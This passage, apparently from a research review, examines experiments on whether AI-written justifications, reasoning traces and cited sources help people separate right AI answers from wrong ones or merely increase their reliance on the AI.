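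People tended to check and challenge answers more when those answers invoked an authority. This fits poorly with the persuasion view, which predicts that such phrases put people at ease. The finding is only a correlation, and people may ask for authorities on the questions they care about most. Still, it suggests that some readers respond to "experts agree" by asking which experts.

People at the copying machine stopped accepting empty reasons when saying yes would inconvenience them more. They may not be as careful with a chatbot, because the person at the copier could see how many pages the stranger was holding, whereas a wrong answer looks no more harmful to accept than a right one. Expertise doesn't reliably help either. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* describes a study of 457 clinicians in which a biased AI that explained its answers lowered their diagnostic accuracy by 9.1 percentage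 points, and the explanations did not help them notice the bias. The figure measures the combined effect of the AI and its explanations, so it doesn't show that the explanations made things worse.

### Is it a mistake to go by fluency?

People often do well to rely on simple cues. A plumber who can say why the boiler keeps cutting out probably knows more about boilers than one who can't, because it is hard to explain something you don't understand. A reader without the time or expertise to check may do best to trust whoever explains well. Steyvers and colleagues found some support for this. On multiple-choice questions where participants chose a different answer from the model's, they were right 33 percent of the time and the model 39 percent, so being sceptical without knowing the subject left them slightly worse off.

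This is a good argument that readers aren't foolish, but it doesn't make their trust warranted. Models that write better may well be more accurate in general, so fluency could help someone choose between two chatbots. But once she has chosen one, she needs to know which of its answers are right, and she can't use fluency to tell if they are all fluent. She can also keep her habit after the facts that made it sensible have changed, as Ana did.

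### Does it matter if the model is nearly always right?

Models are becoming more accurate, and the more often a system is right, the less harm there is in accepting its answers. In the earlier example of 100 answers, justifications raise acceptance of right answers by 10 percentage points and of wrong answers by 20. Whether they do more harm than good depends on how bad it is to accept a wrong answer compared with refusing a right one. The last column below shows the ratio of those two harms above which the justifications do more harm than good.

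| Right answers in 100 | Extra right answers accepted | Extra wrong answers accepted | Break-even harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | 10 | 0.5 times |
| 70 | 7 | 6 | 1.2 times |
| 95 | 9.5 | 1 | 9.5 times |
| 99 | 9.9 | 0.2 | 49.5 times |

Palod and colleagues accept that false trust is rare when a model is nearly perfect, so they made half of the answers in their experiment wrong. Steyvers and colleagues likewise picked questions that their models, now several generations old, answered correctly only 50 to 63 percent of the time. Both experiments therefore contain many more errors than someone would see when asking a current model everyday questions.

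But the gains in the table come entirely from people deferring to the system more often. Telling them that the system is right 95 times in 100 might produce the same gains without showing them any justifications, and unlike the justifications, it would give them a reason to defer. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* goes further and argues that a system that was always right would need no explanations.

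A model with a high average accuracy can still be unreliable on some topics. A model that is right 95 percent of the time overall might be right only half the time about the tax rules for people who move abroad partway through the year. Someone asking about those rules is in the top row of the table, where justifications do more harm than good unless refusing a right answer is at least twice as bad as accepting a wrong one. If the model writes as fluently about these rules as about everything else, she will see no sign in its prose that it is less reliable here. She may also have stopped looking for such signs. *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* (2025) suggests that people who come to trust a model through facile explanations may ask it for fewer explanations later.

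## The view that a justification is worth what the reader can check

When an AI draws a route through a maze, its user can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall, without judging how convincing the AI sounds. Some researchers think that any justification helps people decide well only if, like this route, it makes checking the answer easier than working it out. Otherwise, in their view, it only persuades. They can accept most of the evidence that fluent or long justifications impress people, because the justifications in those experiments usually gave readers little to check.

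### Mazes, passages and prognoses

Fok and Weld (2023) state this view most clearly, in *In Search of Verifiability*. They compare a useful justification to what computer scientists call a certificate. Suppose someone wants to colour the points of a network with three colours so that no two linked points match. Finding a colouring may take a search that grows exponentially with the size of the network, but she can check one by going through the links once. A route through a maze is also easier to check than to find, and a quotation can be too. If an AI says that Einstein was born in Ulm and points to the sentence in a trusted source that gives his birthplace, the reader can confirm the claim in seconds.

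A reader can sometimes check the reasons for a prediction without learning whether the prediction is right. Suppose an AI predicts that a patient will be back in hospital within a year, and justifies this by citing her weak kidneys and two previous admissions. Her doctor can confirm both facts from her file, but many patients with the same record stay well. Fok and Weld make this point about predicting whether a defendant will reoffend, which depends partly on things that neither the judge nor the AI can observe.

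Even when there is a definite answer, a true reason may not help anyone find it. In one of their examples, an AI wrongly classes a film review as positive and highlights the reviewer's praise for the special effects. The praise is real, but the review ends by calling the film terrible. A reader can discover this only by reading the whole review, and by then she can classify it without the AI.

Experiments on tasks like these tend to find that explanations make people more likely to follow the AI, whether it is right or wrong. Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, tested 257 medical students and found that explanations raised diagnostic accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations increased reliance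 on wrong predictions at least as much as reliance on right ones.

How much a reader can check using a justification also depends on the question. If the AI's route through a maze crosses a wall, the reader can tell that the route is wrong, but not that the maze has no way out. If the question is which of three exits is nearest, a correct route to one exit doesn't answer it. Fok and Weld predict that people would need to see the shortest route to each exit.

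According to this view, a justification for a single decision doesn't have to be faithful to how the system reached it. If someone guesses the answer to a puzzle and then constructs a proof, the proof doesn't describe how she got the answer, but it still shows that the answer is right. A printout of every numerical weight in a large model would be perfectly faithful but useless to someone deciding whether to accept an answer. Fok and Weld do allow that faithful explanations may help people learn over time what a system can do.

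Fok and Weld's evidence is a survey of 29 decision tasks from published studies. They judged that the explanations in 24 of these did not let people verify the AI's answer, and they could not credit any of those explanations with making the person and the AI together better than either alone. In the other five tasks, where people could verify the answer, the pair did outperform both. But Fok and Weld sorted the explanations themselves when the results were already known, so they may have been inclined to call an explanation verifiable because it worked. A fairer test would deliberately vary how much effort checking takes.

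### When checking is worth the effort

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, ran such a test. They argue that accepting wrong answers is often a choice rather than an unavoidable bias. People weigh the effort of engaging with a task against what they stand to gain. In its simplest form, the account says that a person checks an answer if:

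chance that the AI is wrong × value of correcting the mistake > effort of checking

This could explain why so many earlier studies found no benefit from explanations. If reading the AI's reasons takes as long as doing the task, they don't save the reader any time in checking its answer.

The five experiments involved 731 people and a simulated AI that picked one of four exits from a maze. Its accuracy was usually 80%. Some participants saw only its choice, while others also saw its route, which went through a wall whenever the choice was wrong.

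| Comparison | Acceptance of wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Highlighted route or none, 10 × 10 maze | No clear difference |
| Highlighted route or none, 25 × 25 maze | No clear difference |
| Highlighted route or none, 50 × 50 maze | Lower with the route |
| Route in words or highlighted, two larger mazes | Higher with words |
| Bonus of 50 cents or 1 cent per correct maze, 50 × 50 | Lower with 50 cents |

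The written routes, such as "left, left, up, right", contain the same information as a highlighted line but are tedious to follow through a large maze. People who got them accepted about as many wrong answers as people who saw no route. By contrast, none of the 15 people who saw routes that turned blue after crossing a wall accepted a wrong answer.

The formula also predicts the effect of the bonus. If the AI is wrong one time in five, checking a maze is worth at most 10 cents when a correct answer pays 50 cents, and at most 0.2 cents when it pays 1 cent. In the last experiment, participants put a higher money value on explanations when the maze was harder or the explanation was easier to follow. Vasconcelos and colleagues had expected highlighted routes to help in the medium-sized mazes too, but did not find this. They suggest these mazes weren't hard enough.

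Mazes are an ideal case for this view, because every wrong answer came with a route through a wall and no right answer did, so anyone who traced the route could tell for certain whether the answer was right. A paragraph arguing that everyone has fingerprints may contain no such flaw, and making it easier to read won't help a reader find one. Palod and colleagues favour two-sided justifications, which are meant to show readers the case against an answer.

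A justification can also affect the other side of the formula by making an answer look more likely to be right, which can reduce the apparent need to check. In the Theta experiment, participants wanted to ask a follow-up question 65.3 percent of the time when a wrong answer came with neither a justification nor sources, but only 27.6 percent of the time when it came with a justification. The fall was about as large for right answers, from 71.4 to 28.2 percent, so the justifications satisfied participants whether or not the answer was right.

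### Sources and visible contradictions

Kim and colleagues also tested whether it helps to give readers outside sources to check. Each participant saw all eight combinations of a right or wrong answer, with or without a justification, and with or without three links to sources. The researchers found that all the links were real and relevant, and mostly led to accurate information. Half of the answers were right, so the share of correct decisions is the average of the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected.

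| Theta's response | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| With a justification | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Justifications made participants more likely to accept both right and wrong answers, whereas sources raised acceptance of right answers and lowered it by ten points for wrong ones. Without sources, participants accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. Sources narrowly reversed this.

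Whether to add a justification to the sources depends on how reliable the system is. In this experiment, adding one raised acceptance of right answers by 6.5 points and of wrong answers by 8.7. At those rates, a justification increases the number of correct decisions only if the system is right more than about 57 percent of the time. Theta was right half the time, so sources alone led to slightly more correct decisions.

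Contradictions within a justification also seem to help readers reject wrong answers. Participants accepted 83.3 percent of wrong answers when the justification was consistent, compared with 69.7 percent for the three whose justifications contradicted themselves. A careful reader can find a contradiction without consulting another source, and 19 participants wrote that they had rejected answers because of contradictions. But Kim and colleagues did not assign the contradictions at random. They arose in the answers to three questions, and people may have doubted those answers anyway.

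### Visual puzzles and law-school questions

The first version of *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) described a "Persuasion Paradox", in which fluent explanations make people more confident without reliably making them more accurate. The August 2026 revision concludes instead that no single form of support is best for every task.

One of its three experiments does fit the original title. In it, 27 students solved visual puzzles by working out the missing panel of a pattern. They answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then an explanation, and could change their answer after each. Their accuracy rose from 37.0 percent to 49.8 percent when they saw the AI's answer, and was 48.8 percent after they saw the explanation. Their confidence, on a five-point scale, barely changed when they saw the AI's answer but rose from 3.61 to 3.81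 when they saw the explanation.

The other two experiments compared forms of support, with 20 students in each group. One used similar puzzles and the other used logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law-school entrance test. The AI was right on six questions out of ten. The last column below shows error recovery, Cohen and colleagues' term for how often students rejected a wrong answer and found the right one.

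| Task | Shown with the AI's answer | Right answers accepted | Errors recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | AI-written justification | 84.2% | 16.2% |
| Puzzles | Probability of each option | 75.8% | 37.5% |
| LSAT | Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| LSAT | AI-written justification | 89.2% | 47.5% |
| LSAT | Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% |

On the puzzles, students who saw justifications recovered from about 13 of 80 errors, and those who saw probabilities recovered from 30 of 80. However, the variation across all the forms of support just missed statistical significance (p = .055). The justifications and probabilities also came from different AI models, so the two groups may have faced different kinds of mistake. No form of support made students significantly more accurate than the AI's answer alone.

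On the LSAT questions, justifications clearly helped. Students who saw them answered 72.5 percent correctly, compared with 48.5 percent for those who saw only the AI's answer and 60 percent for the AI itself. The evidence on error recovery is a little less secure, because the paper prints the same test statistic for recovery as for accuracy, and one is probably a mistake.

This result counts against Fok and Weld's view that written explanations of logical reasoning questions do not let people verify an answer. Vasconcelos and colleagues similarly thought that reading an explanation of a text question takes about as much effort as answering it. The quality of the writing may matter more than either group thought. The students did much better with justifications from ChatGPT-5 than with explanations by human experts, which yielded 55.5 percent.

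Cohen and colleagues suggest that someone answering an LSAT question can compare the justification directly with the question, because both are in words, while someone solving a visual puzzle has to translate the words back into shapes. If so, the puzzle justifications failed for the same reason as written directions through a maze. But the two experiments also used different models and different justifications, so we can't tell which difference mattered.

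### How often people check

A justification that people could check does little good if they don't check it. In *Verification Without Distrust*, Pyae (2026) surveyed 153 people, most of them students who used chatbots daily, and 67.3 percent agreed that they double-check a chatbot's information before acting on it.

Records of behaviour show less checking. In the Theta experiment, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link, and participants opened at least one in only about a quarter of the cases where they could. When the answer was wrong, those who opened a link reached the right answer only 37.0 percent of the time, compared with 24.2 percent for those who didn't. Participants also spent about twice as long on a question when they opened links, 2.11 minutes compared with 1.08.

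Kim and colleagues' results may understate how much people check when something depends on the answer. They paid everyone the same amount, so an extra minute of checking earned nothing, and the cost-benefit account predicts that few people would bother. In their preliminary study, 16 people who used ChatGPT while thinking aloud for a researcher opened sources at a rate of 63.8 percent.

In Biswas and Lin's logs of real conversations, users questioned or disputed 28.7 percent of checkable answers overall, but the rate varied widely between conversations. Among conversations with at least five checkable answers, users in the most sceptical tenth questioned or disputed more than 70 percent of them. Conversations this sceptical made up 14.0 percent of those that began with a request for technical help and 5.2 percent of those that began with a writing task. The cost-benefit account could explain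 this difference, since a person with a broken program can run the suggested fix and see whether it works. Biswas and Lin did not test this explanation, and people who ask for technical help may differ in other ways. The logs also don't record clicks, so they can't show how often anyone opened a source.

People apparently check for reasons besides distrust. Pyae found almost no correlation between how much people trusted chatbots and how often they said they checked (r = .01), although a survey this size could have missed a weak one. Ben has good reason to keep checking an assistant he trusts, because each check gives him evidence about the answers he doesn't check. The formula above leaves out this benefit because it includes only the value of correcting the answer being checked.

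### Sources that give no support

The most serious objection to relying on sources is that a link can make an answer look supported without supporting it. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer. Each answer had zero, one or five citations. Some participants got citations to web pages that a search engine had found for the answer, while the rest got random pages found for other people's questions.

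Citations raised trust even when they were random, though random ones raised it less than relevant ones. Five citations raised it no more than one did. Each citation appeared as a number in brackets, and participants had to point at it with the mouse to see the web address. They did this for only 9.77 percent of the answers that had citations, so most of the time they were responding to the presence of a number. Those who did look tended to trust the answer less, either because of what they found or because they already had doubts.

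The chatbot wrote its answer before the search engine looked for pages that matched it, so even the relevant citations were not sources for the answer. Such a page may well confirm the answer, but nobody had established that it did. The court decisions that ChatGPT invented for Steven Schwartz are a more extreme case.

Defenders of the conditional view can reply that a link is a means of checking only if readers open it, so these results count against citations that readers don't open, not against sources in general. That seems right, but the same link that helps a careful reader catch a mistake gives a hurried reader another reason to accept it, and the company providing the link can't choose who reads it. The ten-point fall in acceptance of wrong answers in the Theta experiment also depended on links that were real, relevant and mostly accurate. Kim and colleagues expect that junk or broken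 links would not have helped, and might have made the wrong answers more convincing.

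## Do justifications help people tell right answers from wrong ones?

Few chatbot answers contain links, and people seldom open the ones they get, so a reader often has only an answer's justification to judge it by. Justifications that help readers judge should raise acceptance of right answers more than wrong ones, or lower acceptance of wrong ones, while justifications that merely persuade should raise acceptance of both by similar amounts. Several recent experiments on this question have produced more mixed results than some of the researchers' summaries suggest.

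### Hard science problems

Palod and colleagues wanted to study readers who can't check an answer for themselves, so they gave high-school graduates eight problems each from the mathematics, physics and chemistry entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology. The participants were supposed to know enough to follow a solution but not enough to solve the problems themselves. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, had got four of each person's problems right and four wrong. Participants judged whether each answer was right and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement.

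Five groups of 25 people saw the answers in different forms:

- the answer alone
- the answer with R1's full reasoning trace
- the answer with a short summary of that trace
- the answer with a one-sided justification, a post-hoc text arguing that it was right
- the answer with a two-sided justification, with up to 250 words for the answer and up to 250 against it

Another model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the one-sided and two-sided justifications for both right and wrong answers. In one example, R1 had evaluated an integral correctly, and V3's argument against the answer consisted mostly of mistakes someone could have made, such as getting −1 instead of 1 at an intermediate step.

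The researchers' main measure is *false trust*, the share of accepted answers that are wrong:

false trust = wrong answers accepted ÷ all answers accepted

False trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong, differs from the share of wrong answers that people accepted. Because half of the answers were wrong, the second share is twice the overall acceptance rate times false trust. It was about 54 percent both when people saw the answer alone (2 × 0.573 × 0.473) and when they saw it with a reasoning trace (2 × 0.645 × 0.419).

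| Shown with the answer | All answers accepted | False trust | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.3% | 47.3% | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% | 1.11 |
| Reasoning trace | 64.5% | 41.9% | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% | 1.39 |
| Summary of the trace | 58.5% | 43.6% | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% | 1.29 |
| One-sided justification | 66.0% | 43.9% | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% | 1.28 |
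| Two-sided justification | 57.3% | 40.9% | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 1.44 |

The last column is the acceptance rate for right answers divided by the rate for wrong ones. The paper's tables differ from each other by about a point in places, so the correct judgements don't always match the acceptance rates exactly.

In Palod and colleagues' study, people who saw a trace accepted many more right answers than people who saw only the answer, and no more wrong ones. This conflicts with the paper's conclusion that traces and one-sided justifications are "persuasive but not informative" because they raise acceptance whether or not the answer is right. One-sided justifications did raise acceptance of wrong answers, by 3.8 points, but they raised acceptance of right answers by 13.6. At those rates, they would increase the number of correct decisions for any system that is right more than 22 percent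 of the time.

False trust was highest when participants saw the answer alone, and all four kinds of text reduced it. Yet the paper also reports that traces and post-hoc justifications increased false trust compared with the answer alone, and that only the two-sided kind reduced it. A footnote attributes the high false trust in the answer-alone condition to participants' limited knowledge, which left them unable to tell right answers from wrong ones. That is probably true, but it implies that the justifications gave them useful information.

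The main analysis includes no significance tests, and these differences are imprecise. Each acceptance rate is based on about 100 judgements, so the difference between two groups has a standard error of roughly 7 points, or more if one person's judgements tend to go the same way. The 14.6-point rise in acceptance of right answers with traces is about twice the standard error, so it is probably real. The 7.3-point fall in acceptance of wrong answers with two-sided justifications is about one standard error and could easily be chance.

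Two-sided justifications still led to the least false trust. They also had the best combined score, which treats accepting a wrong answer as worse than refusing a right one (0.606, against 0.547 for the answer alone). This is encouraging, but the two-sided texts could be twice as long as the one-sided ones, so the result can't show that arguing both sides caused the improvement.

### Traces that fail to convince

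After each judgement, participants said whether the reasoning had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. Their responses give more support to the persuasion view.

Participants had accepted 86.7 percent of the answers whose traces they called helpful, but only 35.6 percent of those whose traces they called unhelpful. Calculating from the published percentages, I find that about 55 percent of the answers in the first group were right, compared with 44 percent in the second. A helpful rating therefore had a likelihood ratio of about 1.2 as evidence that the answer was right. For one-sided justifications, the same calculation gives 51 and 47 percent, and a ratio of about 1.03.

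Whether participants found a one-sided justification helpful was therefore almost unrelated to whether the answer was right. "Persuasive but not informative" fairly describes that impression of helpfulness, but not the justifications as a whole, since people who read them accepted more right answers than wrong ones. They must have been using something in the text besides a general sense that it had helped.

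When each correct judgement earns 25 cents and each mistake costs 25 cents, it makes sense to accept every answer that has a 55 percent chance of being right. But 55 percent would be far too low for a decision about medication, and the experiment doesn't show whether people would demand better odds there.

Traces seem to have been most useful when participants found them unconvincing. Participants judged 66.7 percent of answers correctly when they called the trace unhelpful, compared with 55.8 percent when they called it helpful. A rambling trace may reveal that the model had difficulty with a question, which a polished justification would hide. If so, companies that replace traces with tidy summaries may be removing the traces' most useful feature. But participants rated the traces after judging the answers, so some may have called a trace unhelpful because they had already rejected the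 answer.

They also rated the one-sided justifications most helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer (83.0 percent) and the traces least helpful (56.5 percent). But V3, which wrote the one-sided justifications, had no part in producing the answers.

How much a justification helped also depended on what its reader knew. Before seeing each answer, participants said whether they could solve the problem.

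| Shown with the answer | "I know the answer" | "I might solve it given more time" | "I cannot solve this" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80.0% | 47.4% | 46.7% |
| Reasoning trace | 63.6% | 61.7% | 58.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 79.2% | 51.8% | 57.0% |
| One-sided justification | 76.9% | 61.0% | 51.2% |
| Two-sided justification | 61.5% | 64.0% | 56.7% |

The percentages are the share of judgements that were correct. People who couldn't solve a problem did no better than guessing when they saw only the answer, and somewhat better than guessing when they saw a trace. This improvement is mildly surprising if a justification is worth only what its reader can check, though in mathematics following a solution is often much easier than finding one, which could explain it. People who thought they knew the answer did best with no justification. Some of these groups, particularly the first, made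 few judgements, so the ranking of the different forms could easily change in a larger study.

### When the reader knows something that the AI doesn't

The participants in that experiment usually had less knowledge than the AI. At work, people often have some knowledge that the AI lacks. For example, a manager may have interviewed a job candidate when the AI has only the CV. Even sound reasons from the AI can do harm if they make her forget what she noticed at the interview.

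In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) tested this with 752 people who played hiring managers. Each candidate had ratings from 1 to 5 for education, experience and personality fit. A formula that weighted education at 1, experience at 1.2 and personality fit at 1.5 determined who was worth hiring. Participants studied ten past decisions to work out the pattern. They then judged 20 candidates from their education and experience alone, and 20 more from all three ratings.

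Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended whether to hire each candidate without seeing the personality ratings, and the researchers told participants this. For each candidate, participants made their own decision, saw the recommendation and then decided again, earning 7.5 cents for each correct decision. One group saw only a message that the AI was thinking. The other groups watched its reasoning appear word by word, in either an extensive version that reached the recommendation by three different routes or a brief version that gave only one of them.

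| | No reasoning | Brief reasoning | Extensive reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI, without the personality rating | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreement with the AI, with the personality rating | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Gain in accuracy from the personality rating | 18.2 points | 16.2 points | 15.0 points |

Participants sensibly agreed with the AI less when they had a personality rating that it lacked. But those who saw its reasoning still agreed with it on about four more candidates per hundred than those who didn't. The reasoning can't have justified this extra agreement by accounting for the personality rating, because it could only cover education and experience, which participants could already see.

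Chen and colleagues chose the task so that people would be less accurate than the AI without the personality rating and more accurate than the AI with it. People would therefore do better to defer to the AI in the first half and trust their own judgement in the second. Seeing the AI's reasoning made people more likely to defer in both halves. We would expect this if the reasoning simply persuaded them, and it is hard to reconcile with the hope that reasoning shows people when to defer.

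The fall in the gain from 18.2 to 15.0 points is harder to interpret. The gain is the change in accuracy between the two halves of the experiment, and reasoning had already made people slightly more accurate in the first half. Part of the 3.2-point drop therefore reflects a higher starting accuracy rather than worse later decisions. The main results also don't separate agreement with right advice from agreement with wrong advice. Agreement clearly rose (p < .001), even though everyone had committed to an answer before seeing the AI's.

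Extensive reasoning had no more effect than brief reasoning. Steyvers and colleagues found that longer justifications made people more confident, but they measured the probability people assigned to an answer. That measure may detect small differences that a choice between hiring and rejecting doesn't show.

### Trying harder to persuade

If justifications raise reliance because they persuade, more persuasive ones should raise it further. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* tested this with 320 people. Half predicted whether a secondary-school student would pass a course, and half predicted whether someone in a 1994 census earned more than a certain income. All of them saw a table of facts about the person and a prediction by OpenAI's GPT-4o. Some also read an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

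Before collecting any data, the researchers predicted that more persuasive explanations would raise reliance and lower accuracy. Accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups (p = .44), but reliance did (p = .03). Contrary to the prediction, the neutral explanations raised reliance most clearly, the persuasive ones somewhat less, and the extremely persuasive ones not significantly. The extremely persuasive explanations also slowed people down, and their exaggerated and manipulative language may have put people off.

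This result fits a version of the persuasion view in which the presence of reasons matters more than rhetoric. It also suggests that a company could word its system's justifications soberly and still increase reliance on wrong answers. But the evidence that reliance on wrong predictions rose comes from an exploratory analysis, so it needs replication. About 30 percent of participants beat the AI when they saw only its prediction, and 31 percent did with neutral explanations. With the two persuasive styles, 23 and 24 percent did, but the differences were not significant.

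People learned after each prediction whether they had been right, which should have taught them how far to trust the AI. It was right about 67 to 76 percent of the time, so they saw it make plenty of mistakes. But 20 predictions are probably too few to learn which kinds of explanation come with wrong answers. There may also have been nothing to learn, since a wrong prediction can come with true reasons.

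### Screening ideas for a competition

*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment with real decisions, in which 228 people made 3,002 decisions about 48 entries to a competition. According to a summary by the D^3 Institute at Harvard, the competition was MIT Solve's 2024 Global Health Equity Challenge, and the evaluators were 72 experts and 156 community screeners. Some evaluators worked alone, some saw whether GPT-4 would pass or fail each entry, and others also saw its reasons.

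The experiment has gone through several versions, and their conclusions differ. In the 2025 conference version, both groups with AI help made better decisions than people working alone, and the reasons brought no further improvement. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) quotes the newest version as finding that recommendations alone improved decisions but recommendations with reasons did not. The reasons made evaluators especially likely to follow GPT-4 when it recommended rejection, including when a panel of experts would have let the entry through. Evaluators also made fewer "productive overrides", the researchers' term for spotting a bad recommendation and ignoring it.

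The reasons affected overall agreement much less than the recommendations did. According to Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a consultancy's account of the new version, evaluators' decisions matched GPT-4's about 75 percent of the time whether or not they saw its reasons. Evaluators who didn't see its recommendations matched it 54 percent of the time. If the reasons led people to follow more of GPT-4's recommendations to reject an entry, then either they also led people to follow fewer of its recommendations to pass one, or the change in agreement was too small to show in the rounded figures.

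Lane and colleagues think that people relied on the reasons instead of checking. Someone with 13 entries to get through and a tidy list of faults may not go back to the entry to see whether the faults are real. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) provides some independent evidence of this. Researchers tracked people's eyes as they considered an AI's proposed changes to a rota. When given explanations, people looked more at the explanation and less at the rota. They liked the explanations, but accepted no more of the advice and felt no more confident.

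An earlier draft of the competition study, *The Narrative AI Advantage* (2025), reported that evaluators who engaged more deeply with the AI overrode it more often, especially when it gave reasons. This is consistent with the newer result if the few people who study the reasons find faults in them, while the many who skim them are reassured. But the people who read closely may be those already inclined to disagree.

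Nobody knows yet which entries would have improved anyone's health, so the researchers compared evaluators' decisions with those of four experts. An evaluator who rejected an entry that the experts liked may have been right. The study shows only that GPT-4's reasons moved people away from the experts' judgement, towards rejecting more entries. This is a serious drawback for a competition that hopes to find unusual ideas, since a rejected entry gets no second look, whereas a weak one that gets through will probably fail at a later stage.

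### Noticing flaws in the reasoning

The experiments so far measure what people do with answers. In *Critical or Compliant*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested whether people notice flawed reasoning. They gave an AI 400 moral scenarios, each with a picture and a short text, and had it reason to a verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable. They then introduced one of three flaws into some of the reasoning: an omission of a premise or step that the conclusion needed, a contradiction between two parts, or a hallucinated detail that was not in the picture or text.

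Each of 800 people saw one scenario and then said, in order, whether the reasoning contained an error, how far they agreed with the verdict, and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgements. They rated their agreement and trust on seven-point scales.

| Reasoning | Said there was an error | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Omission | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
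| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Hallucination | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

According to the paper's abstract, users often equate trust with agreement, regardless of flaws in the reasoning. Agreement and trust were closely correlated (r = .82), but the table shows that readers did respond to flaws. They were more than four times as likely to report an error when the reasoning contradicted itself as when it was sound, and they trusted the system less when its reasoning was flawed. Those who noticed an error in flawed reasoning gave the system an average trust rating of 1.99, compared with 3.12 for those who missed it.

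Omissions were a greater problem. Most people missed them, and in 27.5 percent of cases with an omission, people missed it and still rated their agreement or trust at 5 or more. Park and colleagues also found that omissions were the most common fault in the reasoning of six current models. When a premise is missing, readers have no faulty statement to point to, and they may assume that the AI left the premise out because it was obvious. Models asked to find the same errors also had the most trouble with omissions. When asked specifically about missing premises, a model caught 90 percent of them but also wrongly flagged half of the sound reasoning.

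The researchers also rewrote the reasoning in three tones, including a hedged one that used words such as "might" and "perhaps" and a confident one that used words such as "definitely" and "obvious".

| Tone | Said there was an error | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 50.4% | 3.70 | 2.56 |
| Neutral | 47.0% | 3.85 | 2.70 |
| Confident | 40.5% | 3.78 | 2.70 |

Confident wording made people less likely to report an error but hardly changed their agreement or trust. Park and colleagues take this to mean that confidence suppresses scrutiny, but that is uncertain. The three percentages for tone average 46, whereas people reported errors in 58 percent of the flawed cases, so the percentages for tone seem to include cases with sound reasoning too. If so, part of the effect may be that confident wording made people less willing to report any error, real or imagined, which would not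 make them worse at telling flawed reasoning from sound. But the effect was largest for omissions, so people probably did miss some real errors because of the tone.

The experiment's design makes people look more careful than they would be in ordinary use. Each participant judged only one piece of reasoning, and the first question was whether it contained an error, which chatbots don't normally ask. The experiment also had no group that saw a verdict without reasoning, so it can't show whether flawed reasoning is worse than none.

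### Why the results differ

The experiments' results are more consistent on reliance than on accuracy. In those that compared answers with and without justifications, justifications usually increased people's agreement with the AI's answers by a few points.

| Experiment | How accurate the AI was | Effect on agreement | Effect on decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palod and colleagues | 50% | Up 7 points with a trace, 9 with a one-sided justification | 5 to 7 points more accurate |
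| Chen and colleagues | Worse than people who had the personality rating | Up 4 points | Smaller gain from that rating |
| *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* | 67 to 76% | Up, mainly with neutral wording | No clear change |
| Lane and colleagues | Compared with four experts | Up for rejections | No better than the recommendation alone |

These effects are small compared with the effect of seeing the AI's recommendation at all, which moved agreement by about 21 points in the competition. For anyone worried about people deferring to AI, the first concern should probably be whether people see its answer before forming their own.

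The task may explain much of the difference in accuracy. The science problems had definite solutions, so each step of a justification either followed or didn't, and a reader who could follow only some of the steps could still check those. Readers can't check a prediction about whether a student will pass, or a decision about which health project deserves funding, in the same way. This difference fits the view that justifications help to the extent that readers can check the answer, as does Cohen and colleagues' finding that written justifications helped students with law-school logic questions. But the studies also differed in their participants, models and pay, and the benefit in the science experiment is uncertain.

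When justifications help, they seem to do so mainly by getting people to accept right answers, and seldom to reject wrong ones. Traces followed this pattern in the science problems. So did the explanations in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on AI advice that combined several kinds of data. Those explanations raised the odds of a correct decision by about 16 percent, but people overrode wrong advice about as often with them (37.7 percent of the time) as without them (40.0 percent). The researchers warn against reading the overall gain as a sign that people got better at telling good advice from bad.

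Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how often the AI is right. In the medical experiment by Khanna and colleagues, which covered 3,855 diagnostic decisions, the AI was right in 73 percent of cases. Explanations raised accuracy by 6.3 points in those cases, which adds 4.6 correct diagnoses per 100 cases overall. To cancel that gain, explanations would have to lower accuracy by more than 17 points in the other 27 percent of cases. A hospital might still decide against explanations if they led doctors to miss diagnoses they would otherwise have got right, and if those errors did more harm than the ones explanations prevented.

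Justifications seem to raise agreement whether or not participants are paid for accuracy. They did so in the science and hiring experiments, which paid for correct decisions, and in the experiment on predicting grades and incomes, which paid a flat fee. But the payments were small, and no one has shown that the effect persists when readers could lose their jobs over a mistake.

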